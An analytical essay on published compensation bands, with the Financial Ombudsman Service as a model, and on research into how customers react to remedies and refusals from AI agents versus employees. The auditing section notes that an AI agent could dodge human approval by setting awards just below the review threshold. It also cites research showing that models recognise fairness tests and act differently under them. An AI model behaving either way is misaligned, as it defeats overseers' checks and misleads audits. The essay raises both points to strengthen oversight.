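The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between financial businesses and their customers. It expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28 (Professional Adviser, *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28*, 2026), so it needs a way to keep a very large number of awards comparable. Businesses have no discretion over whether to pay the awards it orders, but the Ombudsman has wide discretion over the amount. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Compensation for distress or inconvenience* shows how it limits that discretion.

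| Award | Typical effect on the customer |
|---|---|
| Apology, or less than £100 | A small one-off error or short delay, quickly put right |
| £100–£300 | Some distress or inconvenience that takes reasonable effort to sort out and lasts days or weeks |
| £300–£750 | Considerable distress or significant disruption, usually over many weeks or months |
| £750–£1,500 | Substantial distress or serious disruption over many months, sometimes more than a year |
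| £1,500–£5,000 | Sustained distress or severe disruption, typically for more than a year |
| Over £5,000 | The most extreme effects |

The band depends partly on how long the effects last and how much work they cause the customer, though a serious short-term effect can also justify a higher band. The Ombudsman is likely to award more to a vulnerable customer, particularly if the business knew about the vulnerability. It may award less if the customer could have limited the harm. It doesn't compensate for everyday annoyances such as a busy phone line, or for events outside the business's control.

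The Ombudsman considers everyone's time equally precious, so it doesn't use a customer's hourly rate to value the time she spent sorting out a mistake. It would value Ben's four hours the same as Chloe's. It treats lost wages separately, as a financial loss.

The same mistake can still lead to different awards. In an example from the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Understanding compensation for distress or inconvenience*, a bank sends Susan's statement to a neighbour, who hands it over unopened. Another bank sends Roland's statement to his father. Roland would probably get more than Susan because his father opens the statement by accident and tells the family about Roland's finances, which starts an argument.

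The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5821590* is a published decision about Mr P, a Tesco Bank customer trying to recover money for an unfinished kitchen. In September 2024 he told the bank that he was vulnerable and wanted it to handle everything as one claim. In mid-December it asked him to make a separate claim through another bank. It had also sent him confusing letters, for which it paid him £50. The Ombudsman's investigator thought £50 might be fair for an average customer but recommended £175 for Mr P, and the ombudsman who decided the case agreed. His vulnerability moved the case up a band. The decision gives no reason for choosing £175 over £125 or £250, which are in the same band.

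In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6226369*, Halifax had closed nine of Mrs D's accounts by mistake. An investigator thought the £800 it had paid her was enough. The ombudsman also counted £600 that Halifax had advanced for her bills and did not want back, and found the total of £1,400 fair. Both figures fall in the £750–£1,500 band, so the band alone could not settle the amount, and the ombudsman's reasons were more informative. The ombudsman did not count a life insurer's decision not to cover her yet, because the insurer had relied on events before the closure. The defaults on her credit record did not count either, because lenders must have started that process earlier. Mrs D may disagree, but she can see which losses counted and challenge specific facts.

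### The airline's policy

The airline in the running example could adopt one band of $50 to $100 for minor disruptions and another of $200 to $400 for serious ones (the amounts are invented). The published policy would list what makes a disruption serious, such as a missed funeral or a cancelled medical appointment, and what changes the amount within a band, such as an unplanned night away. Loyalty status and the tone of a complaint would not affect the amount.

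When the cancellation appears in the operations record, ordinary software sends all three passengers $50 and a short form asking whether they suffered any of the listed consequences. Chloe gets her $50 without asking. Ben complains firmly but still gets $50, because his four-hour delay caused none of the listed consequences. He keeps the lounge access and extra miles that his loyalty programme gives him on every trip, but they are not part of the remedy.

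Ana reports the funeral and attaches the notice. An AI agent checks the date against her booking and places her case in the serious band. It proposes $300 in total because she missed the entire event and could not attend it later, and it records that reason. Awards above $250 need a person's approval, and the payment tool can enforce this, as commercial refund limits already do. An employee reads the reason and the notice, then approves the remaining $250.

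The three passengers receive $400 in total, compared with $225 under the flat $75 payment. Ana gets six times as much as Chloe, and the airline can explain the difference without discussing how often either of them flies.

The approval rule catches only awards that may be too high. If the agent misreads the notice and leaves Ana with $50, no employee will see her case unless she objects. An agent could also avoid handing over cases by awarding exactly $250. The airline should have employees review a random sample of small awards and check whether a suspicious number fall just below the limit.

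### Rerunning a case with one detail changed

The airline can test whether an AI agent follows the policy by rerunning past cases with one irrelevant detail changed. For example, it could make the customer polite in one version of a case and firm in the other, then compare the awards. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts the method's long history in research on employers, who received résumés that differed only in the applicant's name.

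In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 such pairs, the firm version gets more money in 30, the polite version gets more in 10, and the rest get equal awards. The awards differ in 4% of pairs, which measures how unstable the decisions are. The firm version comes out ahead more often by 2 percentage points, which measures favouritism. If tone had no systematic effect, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur in only about 2 in 1,000 audits. An audit that reported only the average difference in awards could miss instability entirely, because gains and losses cancel out.

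The airline also needs to rerun some cases unchanged. In tests by Priest, GPT-4o mini chose the same one of three outcomes for identical complaints 97.2% of the time, so a 3% difference between polite and firm versions might have nothing to do with tone. Even if 300 pairs produce no differences, the true rate of differences could still be as high as about 1%, using the standard approximation of 3/*n* for a 95% upper limit.

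Changing only one detail of a complaint is hard. Priest had two other models check the complaints rewritten for the writing-style test. One found that 3.3% of the rewrites had changed a fact enough to affect the remedy, and the other found 11.7%. The airline should check its edited cases for such changes. It should also test a detail that ought to affect the award, such as a missed funeral. If adding one leaves the award at $50, the agent may be treating polite and firm customers equally only because it ignores what they write.

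The agent may also detect that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models applications for jobs, loans and medical priority that differed only in the applicant's name. When four of these applications appeared side by side, the models always ranked them equally. When asked what such requests were for, the models called them fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equally when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties reveal little about how the models treat people whose cases differ. An airline can make its audit less obvious by scattering edited cases among ordinary ones and submitting them one at a time.

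The format of a test can also affect the measured bias. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tested 14 models on requests for aid money and found that the direction of bias depended on whether the models rated requests singly or ranked them together. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in their three areas, but being listed first helped an applicant about as much as the largest demographic effect they measured. The safest approach is to test the agent in the same kind of conversation, with the same tools, that customers use.

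If an audit finds a problem, the airline must also test the fix. Priest rewrote every complaint in one standard style before the decision. This nearly removed the small advantages GPT-4o mini gave to writing that sounded more educated or higher in status, but it reversed two gaps in another system and did not make individual decisions more stable. The rewriting also made complaints sound less emotional, which could hide distress from a company that wants to help vulnerable customers.

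### Treating similar people similarly

The audit tests a special case of a criterion from computer science. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly, and stated this as

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

Here *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, on a scale from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1. *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each outcome for person *x*, and *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. One choice for *D* is half the sum of the absolute differences in each outcome's probability.

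If tone is irrelevant, polite and firm versions of Chloe's case are at distance 0, so each outcome must be equally likely for both. Suppose the agent awards $100 instead of $50 in 2% of polite runs and 10% of firm ones. Then *D* is ½(0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08, and the agent fails the criterion. Chloe's and Ana's cases are far apart because of the funeral, so the criterion allows very different awards.

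Bands themselves can fail the test, because two passengers with almost identical delays can fall on either side of a boundary, and one could be certain of $100 and the other of $200. Dwork and colleagues' framework allows the *chance* of the higher payment to rise gradually with the length of the delay, but the wheel experiments by Nazifi and colleagues suggest that customers dislike lotteries after serious failures. Raising the amount gradually and closing the gap between the bands would be more acceptable. The airline would then need to measure *D* in dollars, because the version above treats a $5 difference as no smaller than a $350 one.

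Applying the criterion also requires someone to decide who counts as similar. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that similarity depends on context and is hard to define. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. A published remedy policy partly defines similarity by listing the factors that count. The criterion can then help identify an airline that breaks its own rules but, like consistency, it can't determine whether loyalty status should be one of those factors.

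### Judgment at the edges of a band

Critics can reply that bands only move discretion from the amount to the choice of band. The Financial Ombudsman Service's bands depend on the difference between "considerable" and "substantial" distress, and people will judge that difference differently. In one of its case studies, a bank closed Geraldine's account when it meant to close her twin sister's. The bank offered her £50, and the Ombudsman raised this to £300.

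More rules may not help either. The United States introduced guidelines and mandatory minimums for criminal sentences in the 1980s, partly to make sentences more consistent. Covey writes in *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law* that it is far from clear whether they reduced unwarranted differences. Reiss argued that detailed rules can create discretion because officials can choose which rule to apply.

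Geraldine's case suggests that better information can resolve some of these disagreements. The bank had not really asked how much time she had spent on the problem. She gave the Ombudsman phone bills showing she had spent most of a day calling companies about missed payments, on top of more than two hours on the phone with the bank. An airline can ask for such facts on its form and list common serious losses in its policy, so nobody has to decide whether missing a funeral is "substantial".

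Some judgment will remain, but it will affect the amount less. Two employees who agree that Ana's case is serious can differ by at most $200. If they disagree about the band, they could differ by as much as $350, so the airline should focus its reviews on cases near the boundary. Published examples could help employees decide those cases, but they might not help an AI agent. In Ng and colleagues' tests, example cases undid most of the gain from written procedures.

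### Claims written to fit the bands

Dishonest customers can also use a published list to decide what to claim, and AI makes a convincing claim easy to write. Buck (2026), in *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, warns that AI helps people express legitimate concerns but also produces long, authoritative-looking complaints with little evidence behind them. Buck runs a financial business and so has an interest in the matter. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, reports that complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. AI was one suggested cause, along with housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights.

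Research for the Legal Ombudsman found that AI was more likely to discourage people from complaining than to encourage them, according to Rose (2026), in *LeO*. Published bands don't seem to have filled the Financial Ombudsman Service with professional claims either. Claims managers, who take a share of any award, brought only 3% of its cases between April and June 2026, International Adviser's *FOS sees slight uptick in complaints in second quarter* (2026) reports. That figure is weak evidence because it doesn't count people who tailor their own claims.

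Publishing an amount doesn't oblige anyone to pay it without proof. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *An early bank account closure disrupts Huy and Chiyo's business*, a couple asked for £7,500 after a bank closed their business account too soon. The bank had offered £300, and the Ombudsman recommended £4,750, including £4,000 for disruption to their trading.

The airline can estimate how much publishing the list might cost. In the earlier example of 1,000 passengers with cancelled flights, 3% of those without a serious loss made one up, producing about 29 false claims. If publishing the list doubled that rate and the airline paid every claim $250 on top of the basic $50, it would lose about $7,400 more. Asking for a document would prevent most of this loss but would also deter some honest claimants.

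Honest customers can use published criteria too. In a case before the Complaints Commissioner (2025), who reviews complaints about UK financial regulators, a man argued that the Financial Ombudsman Service had not followed its own compensation guidelines and that he met its criteria for an award. He could make this argument, right or wrong, only because the guidelines were available to him.

### Keeping valuable customers

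Finally, a company that adopts bands can no longer offer Ben whatever it takes to keep him. With the invented numbers from the earlier profit formula, the most profitable payment to Ben was $104, which earned the airline $246. A $50 payment earns it $203, so the bands cost the airline only about $43 on Ben. They cost it about $25 on Chloe, because paying her $50 adds only $25 worth of loyalty. Most passengers on a flight probably resemble Chloe more than Ben, so the main expense is likely to be paying everyone. An airline that cares only about immediate profit will object to that much more than to the limit on Ben's payment.

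Some companies may welcome the limits. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Awards for distress and inconvenience* reports that financial businesses told the Ombudsman they wanted more detail on award levels to help them reach a fair outcome the first time. But they had a particular reason to want it, since a customer who rejects their offer can take the case to the Ombudsman, while an airline making a goodwill payment faces no such review.

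The airline can still compete for Ben with better seats, upgrades and a generous loyalty programme, but it must not use these to get around the bands. If Ben gets $50 for the cancellation and a $100 "loyalty bonus" the next morning, the airline has still ranked its customers. To prevent this, the policy could ban loyalty offers triggered by a failure or complaint, and auditors could compare everything Ben and Chloe receive in the month after the flight.

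## How customers judge remedies and refusals from AI and from people

Once the airline has settled on $300 for Ana under its published bands, it must still choose whether AI or a person tells her. It faces the same choice when it turns down a request, as it would if Ben asked for more than $50. Researchers have often tested how people react to the same answer from AI and from a person. People usually respond somewhat better to a person, but the gap depends heavily on the circumstances, and sometimes they respond better to AI.

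### Approvals and refusals

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies in which participants learned that an algorithm or a person had made a decision about them, such as accepting or rejecting an application. They reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a person. After a rejection, it mattered much less who had decided. Managers had predicted otherwise, and companies often hesitate to let algorithms make decisions because they worry about how customers will take a refusal.

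The researchers attribute these reactions to people's tendency to take credit for good news and find someone to blame for bad news. An applicant can more easily conclude that she deserved an approval when it comes from an employee than when it comes from an algorithm. After a rejection, she can protect her self-esteem by blaming the decider, whether it was software or a person. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?*, Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, finds it ironic that participants didn't treat an algorithm's approval as better evidence of merit, since people expect algorithms to be more objective.

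In one of the studies, participants applied to a country club, which accepted all of them. Some learned that a robot had reviewed their application, some that a person called Sam had, and some that an algorithm had. The researchers presented the algorithm as a cartoon man or woman, also called Sam. Participants felt better about the club after dealing with the real Sam than with the robot, but they felt about as good about it after dealing with the cartoon Sam as with the real one.

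Garvey, Kim and Duhachek studied offers instead of applications in *Bad News?* (2023). When an offer was better than people expected, they responded more positively if it came from a person. When it was worse, they were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from AI. In WXYZ's *Chatbots better than humans for delivering bad news, study finds*, Garvey gives the example of a ride to a restaurant that cost $15 and a ride back, over the same distance, that cost several times as much. People tolerated the bad deal better when it came from a chatbot.

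People resent a bad offer less when it comes from software than from an employee, and they also feel less grateful for a good one. Garvey and colleagues explain both results by the intentions people read into an offer. An employee who charges too much looks greedy and one who gives a discount looks kind, but people see little greed or kindness in software. Making the AI more humanlike strengthens the intentions people see in it. That should earn a company more credit for a generous offer, but it could also bring more blame for a stingy one.

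In both papers, customers responded more favorably to good news from a person than from AI. For bad news, Garvey and colleagues found an advantage for AI, while Yalcin and colleagues found little difference. The kind of news may explain the different results, because a rejected application implies something about the applicant, while a high price implies something about the seller.

If the airline refuses Ana's claim because it doubts that she missed a funeral, it is judging her honesty, and she can blame an AI agent for that as easily as an employee. If the airline believes her but decides to keep its money, she may think an employee who writes to tell her is selfish, but she may not think that of software. So using AI might soften the second refusal and make no difference to the first, though this is only a prediction from the two theories.

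The theories also make different predictions about payments. When the airline sends $50 to everyone on a cancelled flight, the payment implies nothing about any one passenger, so nobody can take credit for it and it matters little if software sends it. Ben might take credit for a personal gift from an employee, because it would show that the airline values him. That could be one reason elite customers in the Norwegian research felt like just another customer when they dealt with a chatbot. On Garvey and colleagues' account, even Chloe might appreciate a gift more from an employee, because she could see it as kind.

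Both teams did this work before companies had AI agents built on large language models, but later evidence supports the point they agree on. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 943 results from 327 experiments that compared AI or robots with employees. The average correlation was −0.105 for algorithms and −0.122 for chatbots, where a negative value means customers responded worse to the machine. An unfavourable outcome raised these figures by about 0.155 for algorithms and 0.192 for chatbots, enough to close the gap between machines and employees.

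This result is closer to Yalcin and colleagues' finding of little difference after bad news than to a large advantage for AI. But only about 13% of the pooled results concerned unfavourable outcomes, and probably few of those involved a refused refund.

### Money, explanations and apologies

A remedy usually has several parts, and customers prefer AI for some and people for others. In *Service recovery by AI or human agents*, Fürst, Trißler and colleagues (2025) reported three experiments using videos of customer chats in financial services and healthcare. Customers preferred AI for offering money or explaining what had gone wrong, and a person for apologising or correcting the service itself. They also preferred AI when the mistake was their own and a person when the company was at fault.

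The researchers traced these preferences to how competent, benevolent and honest each kind of agent seemed. This helps explain the split between explanations and apologies, since a customer can check an explanation against the facts, but an apology means little unless the person giving it is sincere. People may also prefer to admit their own mistakes to software because it won't think less of them.

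When an airline offers a goodwill payment for a cancelled flight, using a person makes sense because the airline caused the failure, but using AI also makes sense because the remedy is money. The airline could have software explain the cancellation and issue the payment, and have an employee apologise. Having employees apologise to every passenger would be expensive, but the airline could afford it for the few who suffered a serious loss.

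In *Who did what and when?*, Zhu, Zhang and Wu (2023) measured perceived fairness directly. In two experiments, customers were less satisfied and less inclined to return when a chatbot handled the service recovery than when an employee did. The gap was larger for symbolic recovery, such as an apology, than for economic recovery, such as a refund. Differences in perceived distributive and interactional justice accounted for this pattern.

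An apology from a chatbot predictably seems less respectful. The result for distributive justice is more interesting because it suggests that the source of a remedy affects how fair the outcome itself seems. Gelbrich and Roschk's view of apologies as a form of compensation could explain this. If an apology is part of what the customer receives, one that nobody means gives her less. Zhu and colleagues also found that chatbots did less badly with symbolic recovery when they responded immediately. Software can easily respond quickly, so a prompt apology from a chatbot might sometimes compare well with an employee's apology a week later.

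Giving an AI a human-sounding voice doesn't seem to make customers judge it as favorably as a person. *The Feeling Skills Gap* reports three experiments in which either a voice AI agent or a person tried to fix a service failure. Customers thought the company cared less about their needs when the AI did it. They also saw the AI as less empathetic, which explained why they were less satisfied and less inclined to buy again. The AI was at a disadvantage only when the task called for emotional skill, and did as well as a person when the task called for analysis.

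The researchers attribute this to AI reducing feelings to measurable variables, which customers recognise as formulaic. The idea resembles uniqueness neglect, the worry that software can't account for someone's particular circumstances. Uniqueness neglect could also make customers distrust the amount of a payment, but in these experiments they mainly doubted the sympathy that came with it.

### Forgiving a hotel, a taxi and a takeaway

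The most detailed figures come from *Is a Chatbot More Effective?* (2026), which reports three experiments in China with valid samples of 240, 520 and 995 people. Participants were in their early to mid-twenties on average. Each read about a service failure, learned that a chatbot or an employee had handled their complaint, and rated how far they forgave the company on a scale from 1 to 7. Some failures caused a practical loss, such as damaged luggage, while others, such as rude treatment at check-in, caused a symbolic loss (a loss of respect or status).

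| Failure | Forgiveness with an employee | Forgiveness with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel: poor staff attitude | 4.24 | 3.53 |
| Hotel: damaged luggage | 4.39 | 4.32 |
| Taxi: customer's needs ignored | 4.79 | 3.86 |
| Taxi: some facilities unavailable | 3.52 | 3.46 |
| Takeaway: impatient merchant | 4.57 | 3.45 |
| Takeaway: free item missing | 4.47 | 4.71 |
| Takeaway: rude merchant | 4.12 | 3.29 |
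| Takeaway: paid item missing | 4.48 | 3.69 |

When the loss was symbolic, employees earned more forgiveness than chatbots in every comparison, by 0.7 to 1.1 points (0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations, a large difference). When the loss was practical and minor, they earned about the same amount. In the taxi experiment, participants felt employees gave much more emotional support than chatbots after a symbolic loss (4.86 against 3.55), but chatbots seemed about as responsive as employees after either kind of loss.

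In the takeaway experiment, participants forgave the merchant about equally for a missing free item and a missing paid item when an employee handled the complaint. When a chatbot handled it, forgiveness was a whole point lower for the paid item than for the free one. So people preferred an employee for serious failures even when the loss was practical. But the serious failure here was a missing item from a meal, which is trivial compared with a cancelled flight. If the preference begins with failures that small, it would apply to a large share of complaints to airlines.

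This result about severity needs to be replicated because it comes from one experiment, in which participants rated the serious versions only 0.6 points worse than the minor ones. The paper's statistics also contain mistakes. The three valid samples add up to 1,755, but the abstract gives 1,875. In the hotel experiment, the paper reports the overall difference between employees and chatbots as non-significant with an *F* value of 5.99, but in a sample of that size, any value above about 3.9 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The preference for employees after a symbolic loss is better supported because it appeared in all three experiments.

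These results suggest that the airline should have a person write to Ana, because her loss was serious and emotional. Chloe's loss of four hours was practical, so a prompt message from software may be enough.

### When the company fails twice

Customers may want a person's help more after a company has tried and failed to put things right. *When and How Does Generative AI Outperform Human Agents in Service Recovery?* tested this with a laboratory experiment and four online experiments about live-streaming services. After a single failure, customers were more willing to buy again if generative AI had dealt with it than if a person had, but the reverse was true after a second failure.

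After a second failure, a highly empathetic AI did as well as a person, and it did better than a person when the company also offered compensation. This is the third set of experiments, along with those by Fürst and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, in which AI does relatively well when the remedy is money.

The advantage for AI after a single failure is harder to reconcile with the forgiveness experiments, where chatbots at best matched employees. The measures differ, since a customer can decide to use a service again without forgiving it. The settings also differ. Someone whose live stream freezes mainly wants it back quickly and may have had no previous human contact with the company, while an airline passenger may have spent the day dealing with the airline's staff.

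If the pattern holds for airlines, the number of previous failures would be a useful criterion for handing a case to an employee. The handoff is also easy to automate because the airline already has the record. After three cancelled flights, Ben could get an employee without having to complain firmly enough to be noticed, and so could a passenger with the same record but no loyalty status.

### When the hotel asks the guest to pay

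Companies sometimes ask customers for compensation, so researchers can study reactions to bad news about money when no refund is at stake. *Compensation request to customer* (2025) describes three studies in which people recruited online imagined accidentally damaging hotel property. Either an AI chatbot or a human representative then asked them to pay. Guests who were alone judged the request fairer and felt better about it when it came from a person, while guests with someone else preferred AI.

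Embarrassment could explain the difference. A customer who is with a friend may feel publicly accused by an employee's request but see a message from software as more like a bill. A customer who is alone has less to be embarrassed about and may want to explain to a person how the accident happened.

A similar situation arises when a company doubts a customer's claim for a remedy. Asking Ana for proof of the funeral implies that she might be lying, and she may find that easier to accept from a standard form than from an employee at a busy gate. But the guests in these studies had caused the damage, so they had some reason to feel guilty. Ana has no such reason, so an impersonal request that would spare their feelings could seem cold to her.

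### Finding out that AI wrote the reply

In most of the experiments, participants learn at the start whether they are dealing with AI. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When customers know it's AI*, told them halfway through. They collected 18 complaints from food delivery platforms in China and the UK, along with the merchants' replies, and had a language model write an alternative reply to each complaint. The 180 participants rated replies before learning who had written them, and again afterwards.

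Before they knew who had written each reply, participants preferred the AI's replies to the merchants'. They were satisfied with the redress in 70% of cases for the AI and 58% for the merchants, and with the apology in 66% and 55%. But the AI also offered more, since nobody had to pay for its promises, so the comparison was unfair to the merchants. When a customer complained that the sushi had got worse, the restaurant denied it and offered a voucher, while the AI apologised and promised a refund and credit for a future order. When a customer reported vomiting after a meal, the restaurant referred them to a hotline, while the AI offered an investigation, medical compensation and a refund.

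The second round of ratings is more informative because the replies stayed the same and only the participants' knowledge of who wrote them changed. Satisfaction with the merchants' replies rose after participants learned that a person had written them. The change was statistically significant for the apology and for all three kinds of justice. Ratings of the AI replies changed significantly on only one of eight measures, procedural justice (*p* = 0.03), which could easily be chance with that many tests.

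Disclosure seems to have helped the people more than it hurt the AI. This fits the idea that customers give a person credit for good intentions, although many of these merchants were defensive or offered little. It also gives companies a reason to say when an employee wrote a reply, because customers may otherwise assume that software did.

Reactions may be stronger than average in the cases that matter most. Hao and colleagues report that finding out about the AI did more damage when a complaint was emotional, because people then saw its sympathy as fake. Participants who knew more about generative AI were also more critical of it. This is consistent with the economic games mentioned earlier, in which experience with ChatGPT did not improve people's reactions to a language model.

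### Average reactions to chatbots and algorithms

The experiments described so far differ widely in setting, so an average over many more is useful. Gelbrich and colleagues distinguish chatbots, which hold a conversation, from algorithms, which turn an input into an output without conversation. An AI agent that discusses a complaint is more like a chatbot, and a score that sets the amount of compensation is more like an algorithm. Negative numbers in the table mean customers responded worse to AI than to a person.

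| Reaction | Chatbots | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | −0.054* | −0.169 |
| Competence | −0.132 | −0.087* |
| Judgments of the agent, such as trust | −0.237 | −0.152 |
| Judgments of the company, such as satisfaction | −0.060 | −0.087 |
| Intentions toward the company, such as buying again | −0.087 | −0.061* |
| All reactions | −0.122 | −0.105 |

\* Not statistically significant.

These gaps are small. The correlation of −0.105 for algorithms corresponds to about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the correlation of −0.122 for chatbots to about a quarter. If we picked one customer served by a person and one served by AI at random, the customer served by a person would have the more favourable reaction about 56% of the time for algorithms and 57% for chatbots, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

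Customers also judge a chatbot clearly worse than an employee, for example by trusting it less, but they judge the company only slightly worse for using one. A company that cares about keeping customers might therefore accept the distrust, but for anyone interested in perceived fairness, trust in whoever handles the case matters in its own right.

The effects also differ widely between situations, which the averages don't show. In the forgiveness experiments, the gaps after a symbolic loss were at least twice the pooled figure for chatbots. Algorithms did much better when the task was practical than when it was about pleasure, which is encouraging for refunds. Chatbots did better in embarrassing situations, consistent with hotel guests' preference for AI when they had company. Giving a chatbot a name also helped, but a more humanlike appearance made reactions worse. The cartoon Sam in the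 country-club study had both a name and a human face, so the name may explain most of the effect.

Customers may not act the way they say they would, and there is much less data on how they act. About 30% of the 327 studies involved a real interaction, and two-thirds of those, or around 65 studies, were field experiments. Only 24 of the 943 results recorded how customers behaved toward the company, for example by buying something. Those 24 results averaged −0.014, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

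Gelbrich and colleagues are probably too confident in concluding that customers may be sceptical of AI but choose it and buy from it as they would from a person. The standard error of 0.052 implies a plausible range of about −0.12 to 0.09 for the true gap in behaviour, so it could be almost as large as the gap in intentions. Seven of the 24 results concerned chatbots and six concerned algorithms, which is too few to say much about either. Buying from a chatbot is also different from returning to an airline after its chatbot has refused you a voucher.

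The studies in this analysis ended in June 2023, before most companies had AI agents that could issue a refund. Reactions to chatbots and algorithms improved over the years it covers, so the gap may have narrowed further since then. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) extended the data to November 2025 and found similar averages. The correlation changed from −0.135 to −0.133 for competence and from −0.074 to −0.079 for judgments of the company. But most of the 354 studies were in both analyses, so a recent change in attitudes would barely have moved these figures.

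Miederer and colleagues combined 1,191 results on robots, chatbots and algorithms to examine how the risks of a task affect the way people see whoever performs it. Of these results, 999 compare people's reactions to machines and employees, and the other 192 relate one reaction to another, such as trust to satisfaction. When a task could hurt a customer's self-esteem, machines seemed as competent as people. When the customer could lose face in front of bystanders, the gap in perceived competence grew from −0.141 to −0.418.

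The result for bystanders seems to contradict the hotel study, in which guests with a companion preferred AI. The researchers suggest that people struggle with unfamiliar technology when others are watching, and then blame the machine. That could easily happen at a robot check-in desk. A guest who receives a message about a broken lamp has nothing difficult to operate, so the relief of avoiding an employee may matter more. If so, a passenger with friends at the gate might welcome a refusal sent to her phone but dislike arguing with a kiosk.

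In a third analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) pooled 468 results from 82,751 participants and also found a negative average effect. Their data include cases where a company added AI to a service that had none and cases where AI replaced people. They attribute the negative reaction to prejudice against AI. Customers responded less negatively when told how well the AI performed, which suggests that at least some of the resistance can change.

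The agreement between the three analyses counts for less because Miederer and colleagues built on the earlier dataset and all three draw on much of the same research. Still, the analyses make it unlikely that customers generally dislike AI so much that no company could use it for remedies. But an airline can't predict how Ana will react from an average across product recommendations, robot waiters and loan decisions.

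### Deciding a remedy and delivering it

Customers might care about who decides the amount of compensation or who tells them about it. These roles can be split between people and AI. For example, an employee can read out an amount that software chose, or a chatbot can announce one that a manager chose. One customer might want a person to weigh her loss but not mind who emails her the result. Another might be happy for a formula to set the amount as long as a person apologizes.

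The experiments rarely separate deciding from delivering the decision. Of the nine works described above that ran their own experiments, only the one by Yalcin and colleagues clearly varied who made the decision. *Consumers in the Age of AI*, the dissertation that includes their ten studies, describes the method as changing only whether an algorithm or a human appears to have decided. However, the decisions were acceptances and rejections, not choices about the size of a remedy. Garvey and colleagues varied who administered an offer, which mixes deciding with delivering.

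The other seven studies varied who handled the complaint, asked for the money or wrote the reply. A participant who reads that a chatbot offered €50 may assume that the chatbot chose the amount or that it was following company policy, or may not think about it at all. In Hao and colleagues' study, the AI did choose what to offer, but the merchants made different offers, so the study can't isolate the effect of who chose.

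These seven works can therefore help an airline decide who should speak to Ana, but they provide little evidence about who should set her $300. The finding that customers accept money from AI doesn't show that they accept AI's judgment of how much they deserve. They may simply be content to be paid electronically, as with a bank transfer. Similarly, the preference for a human apology doesn't show that customers want an employee to choose the amount.

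An experiment could separate the effect of who makes the decision from the effect of who delivers it by giving every participant the same $150 and the same letter. Half would learn that an employee had set the amount and half that an AI agent had. Within each half, an employee would deliver the letter to some participants and a chatbot to the rest. If only the messenger mattered, a company could automate its decisions and have employees communicate them. If the decider mattered too, a sympathetic employee could not make up for a decision that customers thought a person should have made. Researchers would need to include refusals as well, since the evidence on approvals suggests that the answer may differ for refusals.

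Many companies will share the decision between AI and people. Gelbrich and colleagues left out studies in which AI supported an employee instead of replacing one, so their averages don't cover this arrangement. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Yalcin and colleagues argue that employees must take an active part, not just watch over an algorithm, if the company wants better reactions. An employee who approves 200 awards an hour may therefore do little to improve how customers feel. In Ana's case, the employee reads the funeral notice and the agent's reasons before approving the payment, and the airline could truthfully tell Ana so.

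Separating the roles also creates an opportunity for abuse. A manager can write a stingy policy and have a chatbot announce the refusals, and customers may be less angry because they see no selfish person. Stone, in a press release also titled *Bad News?*, quotes Kim's advice that AI should deliver bad news, including cancellations, rejections and service failures. Stone also asks whether it is right to use AI to get past customers' resistance to poor offers. According to WXYZ, Garvey advises consumers to remember that there is probably somebody behind the scenes who set up the algorithm and is responsible for the offer.

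For the same reason, a drop in complaints after a company automates refusals doesn't prove that the refusals have become fairer. If the airline cut Chloe's $50 to nothing and had a chatbot tell her, she might resent it less than if an employee had told her, even though she would lose the same $50.

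## Whether discretion loses legitimacy when an algorithm exercises it

Some people may object to any algorithm making decisions about them, while others may object only when it uses judgment rather than applying a rule. The difference matters for the airline's published bands because the airline's software does both. It applies a rule when it pays every passenger $50 after the operations record shows a cancellation, but it uses a good deal of judgment when it reads Ana's account of the funeral and proposes $300. The first group would object to the software deciding either payment, while the second would object mainly to it deciding Ana's.

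### Fairness, trust and legitimacy

Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a decider has the right to make the decision, even when they dislike the result. Ana might think $300 is fair and still believe that software has no right to judge what the funeral meant to her, while Ben might find $50 miserly but accept that the airline can give away its own money as it likes. Trust is a willingness to rely on the decider, and it depends on how able, honest and well-meaning the decider seems.

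A company can therefore test its software for fairness without learning whether its use is legitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises much of the research on fair machine learning for proposing statistical tests without addressing whether the system should have its power at all. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, add that a system can pass such tests and still seem unjust to the people it affects, who then won't trust or accept it. They are still developing their framework and have no data yet.

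Researchers measure fairness, trust and legitimacy with different questions. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) measured fairness with ten items covering distributive, procedural, interpersonal and informational justice, which people rated from 1 to 5. They measured trust with a two-item scale. Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) used the same scale in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, with statements such as "I trust the AI algorithm". In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin measured legitimacy by describing a decision and asking how far people agreed that "This decision is legitimate", on a slider from −100 to 100.

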